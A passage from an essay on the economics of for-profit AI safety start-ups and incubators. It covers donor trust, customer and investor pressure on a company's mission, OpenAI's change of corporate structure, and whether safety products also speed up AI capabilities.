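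Surplus also depends on donors' trust in its organisers, and a hire at Manifund strained that trust in September. Chen and Carol (2026), in *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund*, disclosed that "Carol", who had co-written the essay in favour of companies, was Caroline Ellison, the former head of FTX's sister firm Alameda Research, who had gone to prison for her part in the FTX fraud. Chen said that Ellison was already doing valuable work and deserved a second chance, and he apologised for the pseudonym, which he called a minor deception. One commenter thought that hiring her showed terrible judgement and would damage other effective altruist organisations too. The Surplus companies rely on Manifund for introductions, and some of the people they meet may now be more wary, though the hire has no bearing on the quality of the companies.

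### What customers will pay for

*Should you start a for-profit AI safety org*, by someone who gives careers advice in the field, accepts that safety companies can work but recommends trying a non-profit first. Donors distort a project slightly, because its staff learn to do what donors like, but most donors at least want to improve the world. Pleasing customers can pull a company much further from its purpose, because customers want to improve their own lives. A founder who follows sales will become good at making things that sell but may learn little about preventing a catastrophe.

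In the comments on the same post, a reader replied that even a brilliant test for dangerous independence in AI agents achieves nothing if no AI company uses it. The reader argued that selling the test teaches its inventor what companies will adopt, so the commercial and safety skills are nearly the same in this case, and thought that most new non-profits have no effect on the problem they were founded to solve. The post's defender granted that profit and impact are more closely aligned in some companies than in others, but pointed out that a popular test might measure nothing relevant to extinction. Both are right about this example, because sales can show that a test is usable, but only someone who understands the danger can show that it measures the right thing.

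Surplus's own categories illustrate the problem. Habryka, whose team built the website for *AI 2027*, said it had reached a huge audience and earned nothing, though he thought the film rights might bring in $100,000. Chen agreed that public websites were the hardest of his three categories to make money from, and hoped that donors might one day pay for them after they succeed. He also suggested that BlueDot or 80,000 Hours could charge employers for each person they place. Habryka objected that this would give a careers adviser a conflict of interest, because the job where someone could do the most good might not pay the adviser the most. Chen agreed, and said such a service mustn't always place people at the leading AI companies because those jobs pay the most. A reader of the Surplus announcement noticed that about half of its example projects were non-profits or, in effect, non-profit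 arms of companies.

Strong demand also makes an incubator less necessary. If every hospital wants a tool that stops AI agents from misquoting patients' records, ordinary investors will fund it, and a safety incubator that funds it first may make it available only a few months sooner. Ordinary investors won't fund a device that proves AI chips haven't been tampered with if nobody wants to buy it, so the incubator's money could determine whether it gets built. But the company would then have no revenue until a government required the device. The best candidates are probably products that have a few customers now and would have many more if the law changed, since a patient investor can help these a great deal.

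### Investors and OpenAI's structure

An investor can change a company's purpose more directly than a customer can, for example by replacing its managers or refusing to fund the next year's work. One of several legal defences for founders is to make the company a public benefit corporation, as Seldon helped companies in its first batch to do. Such a company's charter names a public purpose, which its directors must weigh against the shareholders' profits. In Delaware, where many start-ups register, only shareholders with a sizeable stake can sue to enforce this duty, so it is unlikely to be enforced if all the large shareholders prefer profit.

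OpenAI once had much stronger protection than that. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, lists a non-profit parent with undisputed control of the business, limits on how much investors and employees could earn, and a legal framework that required managers to put safety before profit. In late 2024 OpenAI announced plans to overhaul this structure. It needed a great deal of money for computing, and investors had made some of their funding conditional on a change. Critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in.

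In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the idea of ending the non-profit's control, and in October it completed a compromise that both attorneys general accepted. The business became a public benefit corporation and the limits on earnings disappeared. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors.

The record supports the worry about investors, who got rid of the limits on earnings in exactly the situation the founders had designed them for. It also shows that legal structure can matter, because without the non-profit the critics would have had far less to defend. The attorneys general had power over the outcome mainly because they supervise charities. An ordinary start-up that becomes a public benefit corporation has no charity above it, so a founder who wants outside protection of this kind has to arrange it before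 taking the first large investment.

OpenAI is an extreme case, however. A company that sells audits of AI systems might need $5 million to get started. If it has enough paying customers, it can refuse an investor whose terms would threaten its mission, though relying on those customers gives them more influence over the company.

### Safety tools that make AI more useful

OpenAI is also the usual example for the objection that safety work speeds up AI development. In 2017, safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, for training AI systems on people's comparisons of the systems' behaviour. The researchers wanted AI systems to do what people intended. The method later helped turn a language model that only continued text into ChatGPT, which answered questions and followed instructions. ChatGPT's success set off a race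 among AI companies.

Defenders of this research reply that other people would soon have found the method, and that a model which follows instructions is easier to keep safe than one which doesn't. Nobody can test what would have happened since 2017 without it. A safety company has more reason to worry than a research group, because customers often buy safety products so that they can use AI more. A bank that buys a monitor to catch its agent's mistakes will probably give the agent more to do. When a developer pays Andon Labs to find out where an agent fails at running a shop, it learns what to improve in the next model.

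The risk that a safety product will also advance AI capabilities varies greatly between products. A device that detects tampering with AI chips does not make them faster, while a program that automates alignment research might automate other AI research almost as well. Before investing in a company that makes the second kind of product, an incubator could ask the founders which customers they would refuse and whether the company could survive without them.
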